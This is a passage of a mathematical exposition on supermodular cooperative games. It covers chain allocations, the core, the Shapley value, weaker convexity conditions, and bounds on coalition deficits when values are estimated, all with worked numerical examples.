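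A core is bounded, so every point in it is a weighted average of its vertices. The chain allocations therefore describe the whole core of a supermodular game. Different orders can produce the same allocation, and in an additive game they all do. But if every local inequality is strict, as in the running example, the n! orders give n! different vertices. According to Tiwary (2026), in *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games*, no n-player game can have a core with more than n! vertices. For ten players, n! is 3,628,800, so listing the vertices is an impractical way to describe a large core.

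The 1965 memorandum also relates this core to the *stable sets* of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. One allocation *dominates* another if the members of some coalition all get more under it and could make those amounts on their own. In a stable set, no allocation dominates another, and every outside allocation that pays each player at least what they make alone is dominated by one inside. In general, a game may have many stable sets or none, but Shapley proved that the core of a supermodular game is its only stable set. For example, the core allocation (60, 25, 15) dominates (70, 20, 10), which is outside the core, because players 2 and 3 both get more and can make their combined 40 without player 1.

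### Edmonds' greedy algorithm

At about the same time, Jack Edmonds found the same structure in combinatorial optimisation. In 1970 he showed how to maximise a weighted sum over the vectors that a submodular function bounds from above. Schrijver, in *Submodular functions and polymatroids*, explains that the same formulas minimise a weighted sum over the vectors that a supermodular function bounds from below, which include the core allocations.

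Suppose payments to players 1, 2 and 3 are taxed at 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the players want the core allocation with the lowest total tax. Heavily taxed players should be paid as little as possible, and a player is paid least when joining early. The algorithm therefore orders the players from the highest tax rate to the lowest and uses the chain allocation for that order. Here the order is 1, 2, 3, the allocation is (10, 30, 60), and the total tax is 3 + 6 + 6 = 15.

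To prove that this is the minimum, let wᵢ be player i's tax rate, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ. For any allocation u, the total tax can be rewritten in terms of the prefixes:

Σ wᵢuᵢ = (w₁ − w₂)u(S₁) + (w₂ − w₃)u(S₂) + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)u(Sₙ₋₁) + wₙv(N).

The last term is the same for every allocation. The differences in the other terms are at least 0, and a core allocation must give each prefix Sᵢ at least v(Sᵢ). The chain allocation gives each prefix exactly v(Sᵢ), so no core allocation has a lower total. In the example, the formula gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 15.

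The algorithm is called *greedy* because it sets one player's payment at a time and never revises it. The first player gets the smallest amount the core allows, the second gets the smallest amount possible given the first payment, and so on. Supermodularity guarantees that these choices do not lead to a poor result later, as they would in most optimisation problems.

If the members of a coalition T join first, their marginal contributions add up to T's value. So for every coalition in a supermodular game, some core allocation pays it exactly its value. Raising any coalition's value, even slightly, therefore changes the core. This is not true of some other games with a non-empty core. In the shoe game, the left-shoe owner makes nothing alone, but the only core allocation pays them 10.

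The other consequence is that if all the coalition values are whole numbers, so are the payments in every chain allocation. Players who have to share out machines or seats, and can transfer them freely, can therefore find a core allocation without splitting any.

### Ichiishi's converse

By Shapley's theorem, the chain allocation of every order is in the core of a supermodular game. Ichiishi (1981), in *Super-modularity*, proved the converse, that a game is supermodular if the chain allocation of every order is in its core.

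The proof needs only one well-chosen order for each inequality. Given coalitions S and T, let the players of S∩T join first, then the rest of S, then the rest of T, and finally everyone else. The coalitions S∩T, S and S∪T are all prefixes, so each gets exactly its value. The members of T are those of S∩T together with those who joined between S and S∪T. Their total is therefore

u(T) = v(S∩T) + v(S∪T) − v(S).

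Since the allocation is in the core, this is at least v(T). Moving v(S) to the other side gives the set form of supermodularity.

*A generalization of the Shapley-Ichiishi result* (Kuipers, Vermeulen and Voorneveld, 2010) gives a three-player game that is not supermodular and in which some orders fail to give core allocations. Players 1 and 2 make 2 each alone, and also make only 2 as a pair. Player 3 makes 1 alone, 5 with player 1 and 4 with player 2, and all three make 10. The game violates one local inequality, because players 1 and 2 make less together than separately. The order 1, 2, 3 gives (2, 0, 8), which leaves player 2 with nothing, and the order 2, 1, 3 does the same to player 1. The other four orders all give core allocations, so a particular order can give one even when the game is not supermodular. Permutational convexity, a weaker condition than supermodularity, guarantees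 that a particular order does.

The core of this game has five vertices. Four are chain allocations. The fifth, (2, 2, 6), is not, but it is a weighted average of two chain allocations, with weight 0.6 on (2, 0, 8) and 0.4 on (2, 5, 3). Grabisch recalls that in any game, every core allocation is a weighted average of chain allocations. Supermodular games are the only ones in which every weighted average of chain allocations is also in the core.

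Ichiishi's condition is stronger than requiring every vertex of the core to be a chain allocation. The shoe game meets the weaker requirement, because the left-shoe owner gets all 10 by joining last. It fails Ichiishi's condition because, if the left-shoe owner joins first, the next player gets the 10, and the left-shoe owner and the remaining player get nothing even though they could make 10 together. Zinchenko names several families of games that meet the weaker requirement, including assignment games, which describe how buyers are matched with sellers.

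Establishing supermodularity does not require checking all n! orders. *Convexity and marginal vectors* (2002) proves that the share of orders needed tends to zero as the number of players grows. The proof of the converse suggests why. Each local inequality concerns two players i and j and a coalition S, and any order that starts with the members of S, then i, then j is enough to establish it, so at most one order per inequality is needed. For ten players that is at most 11,520 orders, or about 0.3 per cent of the total. For three players, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 cover all six inequalities. The result is more useful in theory than in practice, because checking that even one allocation is in the core can require every coalition's value.

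### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* pays each player the average of what they get over all n! orders. In the running example, the columns of the table of orders add up to 180, 240 and 180, and dividing by the six orders gives a Shapley value of (30, 40, 30).

The same number can be calculated by grouping the orders according to who joins before player i. If S is a coalition of players other than i, its members can come first in |S|! orders, and the players after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Player i's average is therefore

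φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. Player 1 adds 10 to the empty coalition, 20 to player 2, 20 to player 3 and 60 to both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives 30.

In a supermodular game the Shapley value, which is the average of the chain allocations over all orders, is in the core. Every chain allocation gives each coalition S at least v(S) and adds up to v(N), so their average does too. Shapley's memorandum describes this average as the centre of gravity of the core's vertices. Each vertex counts once for every order that leads to it. In the example, the Shapley value is the allocation found in the first section to lie deepest inside the core.

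Outside supermodular games, the average can lie outside the core even when the core is not empty. In the shoe game, the left-shoe owner gets 10 in the four orders where someone else joins first and nothing in the other two, for an average of 6.67. Each right-shoe owner averages 1.67. The left-shoe owner and one right-shoe owner together get 8.33, which is 1.67 less than the 10 they could make on their own.

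Averaging over all orders removes the arbitrary advantage that a single order gives. Suppose a game has ten identical players, and a coalition of k players is worth k². In any single order, the first to join gets 1, the second 3, and the last 19, even though the players are identical. The Shapley value gives each of them 10. More generally, it pays interchangeable players equally, because swapping two players in every order only rearranges the list of orders.

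The contrast is even greater in a unanimity game, where the last member of the indispensable set A to join gets the whole value of 1 and everyone else gets nothing. The Shapley value divides the 1 equally among the members of A. Both allocations are in the core.

Calculating the Shapley value by the formula requires the value of every coalition, whereas a single order requires only n of them. If the players draw one order at random, each player's expected payment is their Shapley value, but the actual payment may still be 1 or 19. Averaging over a random sample of orders makes the payments vary less than a single order does, and can use fewer coalition values than the formula.

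### Payments when the coalition grows

Members of a coalition may worry that newcomers will reduce their payments. Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, studied rules under which this never happens. A *population monotonic allocation scheme* specifies payments for every coalition, not just for N. The payments within each coalition add up to its value, and no player's payment falls when the coalition gains members.

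The chain rule provides such a scheme in any supermodular game. Given a fixed order of all n players, each member of a coalition receives their marginal contribution to the members who come earlier in the order. When the coalition grows, the set of earlier members can only grow, so nobody's payment falls. The Shapley value has the same property if the players recalculate it for each coalition, because it averages these schemes over all orders. Sonmez (2014), in *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems*, credits this result to Sprumont. In the running example, the two schemes give the following payments.

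| Coalition | Payments under the order 1, 2, 3 | Payments under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 10 to player 1 | 10 to player 1 |
| {2} | 20 to player 2 | 20 to player 2 |
| {3} | 10 to player 3 | 10 to player 3 |
| {1,2} | 10 and 30 | 15 and 25 |
| {1,3} | 10 and 20 | 15 and 15 |
| {2,3} | 20 and 20 | 25 and 15 |
| {1,2,3} | 10, 30 and 60 | 30, 40 and 30 |

When player 3 joins players 1 and 2, the fixed order still pays the first two 10 and 30, and player 3 receives the whole gain of 60. Under the Shapley value, players 1 and 2 each gain 15. They have no reason to exclude player 3 under either rule, but only the Shapley value gives them a reason to invite player 3.

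Moretti (2023), in *On the existence of population monotonic allocation schemes for families of operations research games*, says these schemes are meant to provide dynamic stability, meaning that once a coalition has agreed on its payments, no player wants to go back to a smaller one. This is a stronger requirement than having a core allocation in every coalition. Suppose players 1 and 2 each own a left shoe, players 3 and 4 each own a right shoe, and a pair is worth 1. In any group of three, the only core allocation gives the whole 1 to the player whose kind of shoe is scarce. Each player is the scarce one in some group of three, so a monotonic scheme would have to pay each of them at least 1 when all four are together, for a total of at least 4, but the four players make only 2.

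Norde and Reijnierse showed that such a scheme exists if and only if total earnings never fall when players move some of their hours from smaller coalitions to larger ones that contain them, with each player's total hours unchanged. In the game with four shoes, the pairs {1,3}, {2,3} and {2,4} earn 3 in total if each pair works for an hour. If the players spend the same hours in {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} instead, they earn only 2, so this game has no such scheme.

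Every supermodular game has a monotonic scheme, but so do some other games. With one left shoe and two right shoes, the game is not supermodular, yet paying everything to the left-shoe owner in every coalition gives a monotonic scheme. If a supermodular game has whole-number values, the chain rule gives a monotonic scheme with whole-number payments. Other games with monotonic schemes may not have one with whole-number payments, even when their values are whole numbers. Norde and Reijnierse constructed a seven-player example in which all the monotonic schemes include fractional payments.

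Some reasonable rules for choosing a core allocation lack this property, even in supermodular games. The *nucleolus* is the allocation that makes the largest deficit as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty. Sonmez showed that in some supermodular games, a player's payment under the nucleolus falls when someone else joins.

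## Weaker conditions under which some order still works

A game is supermodular if the chain allocation of every order is in the core (Ichiishi's converse). But players dividing a total need only one order whose chain allocation is in the core, and many games that are not supermodular have one.

### A condition on a single order

Granot and Huberman (1982), in *The Relationship Between Convex and Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games*, introduced a condition for one order at a time. Number the players in the order in which they join. The game is *permutationally convex* for that order if

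v(Sⱼ∪R) − v(Sⱼ) ≤ v(Sₖ∪R) − v(Sₖ)

for all prefixes Sⱼ ⊆ Sₖ, including the empty one, and every group R of players who join after player k. In other words, a group of latecomers adds at least as much to a longer prefix as to a shorter one. Supermodularity requires the same for all nested coalitions, not just for prefixes.

This is enough to put the order's chain allocation in the core. Take the coalition {2,4} as an example. Player 1 is missing before player 2, so we compare what {2,4} adds to the prefixes ∅ and {1}:

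v({2,4}) ≤ v({1,2,4}) − v({1}).

Player 3 is missing before player 4, so we compare what player 4 adds to {1,2} and {1,2,3}:

v({1,2,4}) − v({1,2}) ≤ v({1,2,3,4}) − v({1,2,3}).

Adding the two inequalities gives

v({2,4}) ≤ [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + [v(S₄) − v(S₃)] = u₂ + u₄.

For any other coalition, we use one such inequality to fill each gap before a member, and the right-hand sides again add up to the members' payments.

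As a numerical test, permutational convexity saves no work over checking directly whether the chain allocation is in the core. Testing it requires comparing each prefix only with the next one, which leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 inequalities. The direct check involves the same number of coalitions, since it covers every non-empty coalition except the n prefixes, which receive exactly their own value. The condition is useful when the structure of a problem makes it possible to prove all the inequalities at once. One proof can also cover several orders. *A Note on Permutationally Convex Games* (2005) shows that a game that is permutationally convex for one order is also permutationally convex for a related order. For example, swapping the last two players always preserves the condition.

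### Sharing the cost of a network

The *minimum-cost spanning tree game* motivated Granot and Huberman. Several villages want to connect to a water source, either directly or through one another, and each possible link has a cost. The cost c(S) of a coalition S is the cost of the cheapest network that connects all its members to the source without passing through other villages.

Suppose it costs 4 to link the source to village 1 or village 3, and 10 to link it to village 2. Linking village 2 to either of the other villages costs 2, and linking villages 1 and 3 costs 5.

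| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Village 1 lowers the bill by 4 when it joins village 2, but raises it by 2 when it joins villages 2 and 3, because village 3 has already given village 2 a cheap route. A village's added cost can therefore rise as the coalition it joins grows, so the game v = −c is not supermodular. Some orders badly overcharge a coalition. The order 2, 1, 3 charges village 2 10, pays village 1 a subsidy of 4 and charges village 3 2, so villages 2 and 3 together pay 12 for a connection they could build for 6.

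A better order starts at the source and repeatedly adds the village that is cheapest to connect to the existing network. Here that order can be 1, 2, 3, with charges of 4, 2 and 2. Each village pays for the first link on its path to the source. Aarts and Driessen (1993) point out in *The Irreducible Core of a Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Game* that these charges, which are always in the core, can be calculated from the link costs alone, without knowing the cost of any coalition. Twenty villages have 210 possible links but more than a million coalitions. *Proof of permutationally convexity of MCSF games* (1994) extends Granot and Huberman's result to spanning forests, where the network may consist of several separate trees.

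Aarts and Driessen find further core allocations by lowering link costs to make the game supermodular, an idea they take from Bird. They set the cost of each link to that of the most expensive link on the tree's path between its endpoints. In the example, the direct link to village 2 falls from 10 to 4, and the link between villages 1 and 3 falls from 5 to 2. The total for all three villages stays at 8 and no coalition's cost rises, so any charges in the core under the new costs are also in the core under the old ones. Under the new costs, the first village to join pays 4 and the other two pay 2 each. Any village can join first, and all three resulting allocations are in the core, so their average, which charges each village 8/3, is too.

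### Games that fail the condition for every order

*A note on the permutationally convex games* (Alidaee, 1991) shows that a chain allocation can be in the core of a game that is not permutationally convex, so the converse of Granot and Huberman's result is false. The following three-player example is adapted from a family of games in *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games* (Bando, Hirai and colleagues, 2026), with 2 added to each coalition's value per member to avoid negative values. Players 1 and 2 make 2 each alone and 2 in total as a pair. Player 3 makes nothing alone and 4 together with either of them. All three together make 6.

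The order 1, 3, 2 gives each player a payoff of 2, which is the only core allocation, but the game is not permutationally convex for any order. If player 1 comes first, player 2 adds nothing to {1} but makes 2 alone, and the same is true of player 1 if player 2 comes first. If player 3 comes first, the last player to join adds 2 but would have added 4 to player 3 alone.

### Isolated violations

This game violates two of its six local inequalities, and no coalition appears in both. One violated inequality involves the coalitions {1} and {2}, and the other involves {1,3} and {2,3}.

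In November 2026, Bando and colleagues proved that every 2/3-convex game has an order whose chain allocation is in the core. A game is *2/3-convex* if, among any three distinct coalitions, at least two of the three pairs satisfy the set form of supermodularity, v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T). Because any two pairs chosen from three coalitions share a coalition, the definition allows any number of violating pairs as long as no coalition belongs to more than one. Mizutani and Yoshida had earlier introduced the corresponding condition for submodular functions in combinatorial optimisation.

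In such a game, two coalitions can violate the inequality only if they differ by exchanging one player for another. Suppose S and T violate it, and S contains at least two players who are not in T. Let i be one of them, and let A be S∩T together with i. The amount by which S and T violate the inequality is the sum of the corresponding amounts for the pair A, T and the pair S, T∪{i}, so at least one of these pairs must also violate it. The definition rules this out because each of them shares a coalition with the original pair.

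A game is *3-distant convex* if all its violations are of this kind, whether or not those violations share coalitions. Mizutani introduced the idea in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Minimizing k-Distant Submodular Functions* (2024). In such a game, adding one member to a coalition may lower a player's marginal contribution to it, but adding two or more never does.

### Moving one place forward

For 3-distant convex games, Bando and colleagues showed that an order's chain allocation is in the core if and only if no player would get more by moving one place forward in the order.

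Half of this is easy to prove. Suppose player t would gain by swapping places with player h, who is immediately before t, and let H be the set of players before both. After the swap, H∪{t} would be a prefix of the order, so it would get exactly its value. In the original order t gets less, so H∪{t} has a positive deficit.

For the other half, suppose some coalition has a positive deficit. Let T be a smallest such coalition and t its last member to join. The rest of T has no positive deficit, so t must receive less than t's marginal contribution to the rest of T. But t receives t's marginal contribution to all the players who joined earlier, which include the rest of T. In a 3-distant convex game, the contribution to this larger group can be lower only if the group contains exactly one player, h, from outside T.

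Now let H be the set of players who joined before h. The players in the prefix T∪{h} together get exactly its value, so if T has a positive deficit, h gets more than h would add to T. Since h gets what h adds to H, h must add more to H than to T. By the same reasoning, T consists of H and t. So t joins directly after h, and rearranging the inequality shows that t would get more by joining just before h.

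For twenty players, the test takes 19 comparisons. In a 2/3-convex game, one can also build an order that passes it, starting from the back. Any player z can go last, and at least one of any two other players, j and k, can go just before z. If z would gain by overtaking j, then N∖{z} and N∖{j} violate the supermodular inequality, and the same holds for k. Both violations would involve N∖{z}, so at most one of them can occur. Each earlier place can be filled in the same way.

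The first three places need more care, because only one player remains for the first place. Among the last three unplaced players, at most one pair makes less together than separately. If such a pair exists, one of its members must take third place, so that the players in the first two places do not lose by pairing up. There is always a suitable choice. The number of coalition values needed for the whole construction is O(n), meaning it grows in proportion to n. For twenty players, a few dozen values are enough.

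Bando and colleagues illustrate the result with a design firm (player 1), a manufacturer (player 2) and a systems integrator (player 3). A coalition makes 1 if it contains both the design firm and the manufacturer, and nothing otherwise. These two use incompatible technical standards, so without the integrator they also incur a cost of c = 4 and end up with −3. Here are the payments under two of the six orders and the average over all six.

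| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, 2, 3 | 0 | −3 | 4 | No |
| Order 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Shapley value | −1/6 | −1/6 | 4/3 | No |

In the order 1, 2, 3, player 3 gets 4 for removing a cost that arises only because the other two joined first. By the test, player 2 would rather move forward and get 0. The order 1, 3, 2 avoids the problem because players 1 and 2 never form a coalition without player 3. Four of the six orders give core allocations, but the other two move the average of all six, which is the Shapley value, outside the core. Players 1 and 2 would each get more alone than under the Shapley value.

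The example works only if the two firms must carry out the project. If they could do nothing instead, the pair would be worth 0 rather than −3, and the game would be supermodular. Bando and colleagues prove that a 2/3-convex game is permutationally convex for some order if no two players make less as a pair than separately. For such games, Granot and Huberman's theorem already guarantees a working order. The new result still makes one much easier to find, because it needs only O(n) coalition values, while Bando and colleagues' procedure for finding a permutationally convex order needs O(n³).

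Their other application concerns the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which normally decides by consensus. Two states in a dispute cannot veto a decision that directs them to seek conciliation, but conciliation may achieve less if they object. Suppose the decision is worth 5 if nobody objects, 4 if one of the two disputing states objects, 1 if both do, and nothing if any other state objects. Supermodularity fails only for the pair of coalitions that each leave out just one disputing state, so any order works unless both disputing states come last. If they do, the first of them gets 3 and the second gets 1, although the second would add 3 if it joined just before the first.

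### A non-empty core with no working order

Suppose each of three players makes 0 alone, each pair makes 2/3, and all three together make 1. In the majority family, 2/3 is the highest pair value for which the core is non-empty, and the only core allocation at that value is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Every order gives 0 to the first player, 2/3 to the second and 1/3 to the third. The first and third players together get 1/3 but could make 2/3 on their own, so every chain allocation leaves a pair with a deficit of 1/3. Every order also fails the test, because the third player would get 2/3 by moving one place forward. The Shapley value is still in the core, since averaging over the orders gives each player 1/3. In the design example, some orders give core allocations but the Shapley value is outside the core.

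The same game with all values multiplied by three appears in Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026), *Cores of 3-distant convex games*. The paper shows that the core of a 3-distant convex game is non-empty if and only if

v(N∖{1}) + v(N∖{2}) + … + v(N∖{n}) ≤ (n − 1)v(N),

assuming that v(N) is at least the sum of the players' separate values. This is a single inequality from the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, with a weight of 1/(n − 1) on each coalition that leaves out one player. Checking it takes only n + 1 coalition values. In the example, both sides equal 2.

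The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a core allocation whenever one exists, using O(n²) coalition values. It adds the players one at a time, as the chain rule does, but corrects the payments along the way. In the example, it starts from (0, 2/3, 1/3). Player i can get at most v(N) − v(N∖{i}) in the core, which is 1/3 for every player here. Player 2 is 1/3 above this limit and player 1 is 1/3 below it, so transferring 1/3 from player 2 to player 1 gives equal shares. If the game among the players added so far has an empty core, the algorithm uses a different formula for the next step.

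The same paper also gives an economic example of such games, in which firms sell similar products and compete on price. Merging lowers the members' unit cost, and the value of a merger is the profit its members can guarantee whatever prices the other firms charge. In a numerical example with four firms and a unit cost of 2, the game is supermodular if merging lowers that cost by at most about 0.80, and 3-distant convex if the reduction is at most about 1.68.

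If merging lowers the unit cost by 1, the firms contribute roughly 0.92, 4.70, 4.39 and 5.99 in order of joining. The second contribution includes the whole initial cost saving, so the third is smaller. Whichever firm joins third would gain 0.32 by joining second instead, so no order works. But equal shares of 4 are in the core, because two firms make 5.63 together and three make 10.01.

### A guaranteed fraction of each coalition's value

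Even when no order works exactly, the proof for supermodular games can still limit how badly a coalition does. Suppose that contributions to larger coalitions are at least β times those to smaller ones, for some β between 0 and 1:

v(T∪{i}) − v(T) ≥ β[v(S∪{i}) − v(S)]

for all coalitions S ⊆ T and every player i outside T. If β is less than 1, taking S = T shows that no contribution can be negative, so the game is monotone.

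The core proof then works with an extra factor of β. In any order, each member of a coalition T gets at least β times what they would add to the members of T who joined before them. Adding these inequalities gives u(T) ≥ βv(T), so every coalition gets at least a fraction β of its value.

This result is a special case of a lemma in El Halabi and Jegelka's *Optimal approximation for unconstrained non-submodular minimization* (2019). They adapted the proof of Edmonds' greedy algorithm to minimise a difference F − G, where F is nearly submodular and G is nearly supermodular. Setting F to zero and G to v gives the bound above. They also note that β can be hard to compute. The players can calculate the payments without knowing β, but they need it to work out how much each coalition is sure to get.

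In the game where each pair is worth 2/3, a player adds 0 to the empty coalition, 2/3 to a single player and 1/3 to a pair, so the largest possible β is 1/2. Each pair is therefore guaranteed at least 1/3. The first and third players in the order together receive exactly 1/3, so the bound cannot be improved in general. For the four merging firms, β is about 0.93, so every order gives each coalition at least about 93 per cent of its value. In the majority game, a player's contribution can fall from 1 to 0 as the coalition grows, so β is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing.

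*Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games* (2024) calls the set of allocations with this kind of guarantee the *approximate core*. Such allocations can be useful even when the core is not empty. For the spanning tree game, the paper gives a method that may charge a coalition up to four times what it would pay alone. In return, the charges change only gradually when the link costs change.

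A drawback of a guaranteed fraction is that it depends on what the players earn separately. If each player in the game with pairs worth 2/3 also earns 1 from unrelated work, the contributions become 1, 5/3 and 4/3, and β rises from 1/2 to 4/5. The first and third players together still have a deficit of 1/3. But the limit on a pair's deficit rises from 1/3 to 8/15, because each pair is now worth 8/3 and β guarantees it only 4/5 of that.

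### A limit on the deficit

A bound on differences instead of ratios avoids this problem and does not require the game to be monotone. Suppose a player's contribution can fall by at most η as a coalition grows, so that

v(T∪{i}) − v(T) ≥ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) − η

whenever S ⊆ T and i is outside T. By the same argument as before, each member of a coalition T loses at most η relative to what they would add to the earlier members of T. Adding these up gives u(T) ≥ v(T) − |T|η. The full set N has no deficit, and any other coalition has at most n − 1 members, so no deficit exceeds (n − 1)η. Every chain allocation is therefore in the ε-core for ε = (n − 1)η.

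For large coalitions, counting the players outside T gives a tighter bound. Each outsider gets their contribution to a prefix. If the outsiders instead joined T in the same order, each would join a coalition that contains that prefix, so their contribution would be at most η smaller. These contributions to T sum to v(N) − v(T), so the outsiders together get at most v(N) − v(T) + (n − |T|)η. The members of T get the rest of v(N), which is at least v(T) − (n − |T|)η. The deficit of T is therefore at most η times the smaller of |T| and n − |T|, so it never exceeds nη/2.

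In the game where each pair makes 2/3, η is 1/3, so the bound (n − 1)η allows a deficit of 2/3. The sharper bound gives 1/3, which is the actual deficit, because each pair has only one outsider.

The bound nη/2 is also the best possible for larger groups. Suppose half of n players speak only French and half only German, and a coalition makes 1 for each member of its larger language group. Every contribution is 0 or 1, so η is 1. If all the French speakers join first, they get 1 each and the German speakers get nothing, a deficit of n/2 because the German speakers could make that much on their own. With equal shares, each player would get 1/2, and the largest deficit would be n/4.

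## Estimated values along the chain of a supermodular game

Players may know that their game is supermodular without knowing its values. For example, airlines that share a runway can be sure their game is supermodular before anyone knows what each length of runway will cost. Players who have estimates of the values can still apply the chain rule to them, but the resulting allocation may no longer be in the core.

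In this section the true value function v is supermodular. The estimated value function v̂ can be wrong in any way and need not be supermodular, but it gives the correct values for the empty coalition and for N. With the players numbered in their order of joining, the chain allocation from the estimates pays player i

ûᵢ = v̂(Sᵢ) − v̂(Sᵢ₋₁).

The *chain error* eᵢ = v̂(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ) is positive when the estimate for the i-th prefix is too high, and e₀ = eₙ = 0. The payments depend only on the n − 1 estimates along the chain, so errors on other coalitions have no effect.

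In the running example, suppose the players estimate the value of {1} as 16 and the value of {1,2} as 35. The true values are 10 and 40, so the chain errors are 6 and −5. The payments are then (16, 19, 65) instead of (10, 30, 60). Players 1 and 2 together get 35 but could make 40, a deficit of 5. The coalition {2} has a deficit of 1, and no other coalition has a positive deficit.

### A bound from the chain errors

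Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, proved a limit on these deficits while studying how to pay people whose work an AI system draws on. Their Proposition B.1 states that if v is supermodular, the chain allocation from v̂ leaves no coalition with a deficit above

2(|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ₋₁|).

The proof follows Shapley's argument for exact values and keeps track of the errors. It shows that a coalition T whose last member to join is player i receives at least

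v(T) − (|e₁| + … + |eᵢ|) − (|e₁| + … + |eᵢ₋₁|).

This is true of the empty coalition, which makes nothing and receives nothing. For any other T, assume that the claim holds for all smaller coalitions, and apply the set form of supermodularity to T and the prefix Sᵢ₋₁. Their union is Sᵢ and their intersection is T without player i, so

v(T) ≤ [v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁)] + v(T∖{i}).

The bracket is what player i would get if the values were exact. Player i's payment from the estimates, ûᵢ, is lower than this by at most |eᵢ| + |eᵢ₋₁|. The remaining members of T form a smaller coalition, and the last of them joined no later than player i − 1. By assumption, their total payment falls short of v(T∖{i}) by at most

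(|e₁| + … + |eᵢ₋₁|) + (|e₁| + … + |eᵢ₋₂|).

Adding |eᵢ| + |eᵢ₋₁| to this gives the claim for T. No chain error appears more than twice, which gives the bound.

In the example, the errors have sizes 6 and 5, so the bound is 22. The largest deficit is actually 5.

Harris and colleagues write the bound as 4TV, where TV is half the sum of the |eᵢ|. TV stands for *total variation*, which measures the distance between two probability distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The analogy is loose because the prefix values are running totals and do not add up to 1.

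### Errors as transfers between neighbours

The proof counts most errors twice, but each error can affect a coalition's total at most once. The estimate for Sᵢ is added in player i's payment and subtracted in player i + 1's. Overestimating the value of Sᵢ by 6 therefore transfers 6 from player i + 1 to player i, and underestimating it transfers money the other way.

A coalition that contains both neighbours, or neither, is unaffected by the transfer. So for any coalition T, only the errors at its *boundaries* matter, meaning the points in the order where a member of T stands next to an outsider. Suppose there are eight players and T = {1, 2, 5, 7}. The boundaries come after players 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the errors change T's total by

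e₂ − e₄ + e₅ − e₆ + e₇.

The errors e₁ and e₃ do not appear. A coalition of consecutive players, such as {3, 4, 5, 6}, has at most two boundaries, regardless of its size.

We can now bound the deficit. Let uᵢ be the payment to player i if the values were exact. Then

ûᵢ = uᵢ + (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁).

The exact payments are in the core, so they give T at least v(T), and T's deficit under the estimates is at most the amount that the errors take away from its members. The errors do the most harm to the coalition of all players whose payments they lower. Since both lists of payments add up to v(N), the total reduction equals the total increase, and each is half the sum of the absolute changes. Every deficit is therefore at most

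½(|e₁ − e₀| + |e₂ − e₁| + … + |eₙ − eₙ₋₁|).

Each difference |eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁| is at most |eᵢ| + |eᵢ₋₁|, so the new bound is at most |e₁| + … + |eₙ₋₁|, which is half the published bound. In the example, the new bound equals ½(6 + 11 + 5) = 11.

It is also the total variation distance between the estimated and exact payments, if no payment is negative and the total is scaled to 1. For probabilities, that distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, so here it is the largest difference in the total payment to any coalition.

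No smaller bound can hold for all supermodular games, because additive games attain this one. In an additive game the exact payments give every coalition exactly its value, so the errors alone determine the deficits. The additive game in which the players are worth 10, 30 and 60 has the same prefix values as the running example, so the same estimates produce the same errors and payments.

| Coalition | Payment from the estimates | Value in the running example | Deficit | Value in the additive game | Deficit |
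|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 16 | 10 | −6 | 10 | −6 |
| {2} | 19 | 20 | 1 | 30 | **11** |
| {3} | 65 | 10 | −55 | 60 | −5 |
| {1,2} | 35 | 40 | **5** | 40 | 5 |
| {1,3} | 81 | 30 | −51 | 70 | −11 |
| {2,3} | 84 | 40 | −44 | 90 | 6 |
| {1,2,3} | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Player 2 loses 6 to player 1 because the estimate for {1} is too high, and 5 to player 3 because the estimate for {1,2} is too low. In the additive game, exact values would give player 2 only what it makes alone, so the whole loss of 11 is a deficit. In the running example, player 2 would get 30 under exact values, 10 more than it makes alone, so the same loss leaves a deficit of only 1.

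### Which patterns of error do the most harm

Errors of the same size can cause very different losses. Suppose ten players overestimate the value of each of the nine prefixes by 0.01. Each player from 2 to 9 loses 0.01 to the player before them and gains 0.01 from the player after them, so their gains and losses cancel. Player 1 ends up with 0.01 more and player 10 with 0.01 less. No coalition loses more than 0.01, although the published bound is 0.18.

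Errors that grow in proportion to the values are nearly as harmless. If the estimates for the two prefixes in the running example are both 10 per cent too high, at 11 and 44, the errors are 1 and 4 and the payments are (11, 33, 56). The published bound is 10. The sharper bound is ½(1 + 3 + 4) = 4, which is the amount player 3 loses to the other two. In general, if the errors rise from 0 along the chain and then fall back to 0, the sharper bound equals the largest single error.

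The worst case is when overestimates and underestimates alternate. Every second player then loses money to both neighbours, and the sharper bound reaches its maximum of |e₁| + … + |eₙ₋₁|. Using one consistent but somewhat biased method for every prefix can therefore be safer than using a different method for each, even if those methods are about as accurate.

The players usually know only a limit on the size of the errors. If each prefix estimate is off by at most δ, and the players know nothing about the signs of the errors, they can rely on a bound of (n − 1)δ. The published bound is 2(n − 1)δ.

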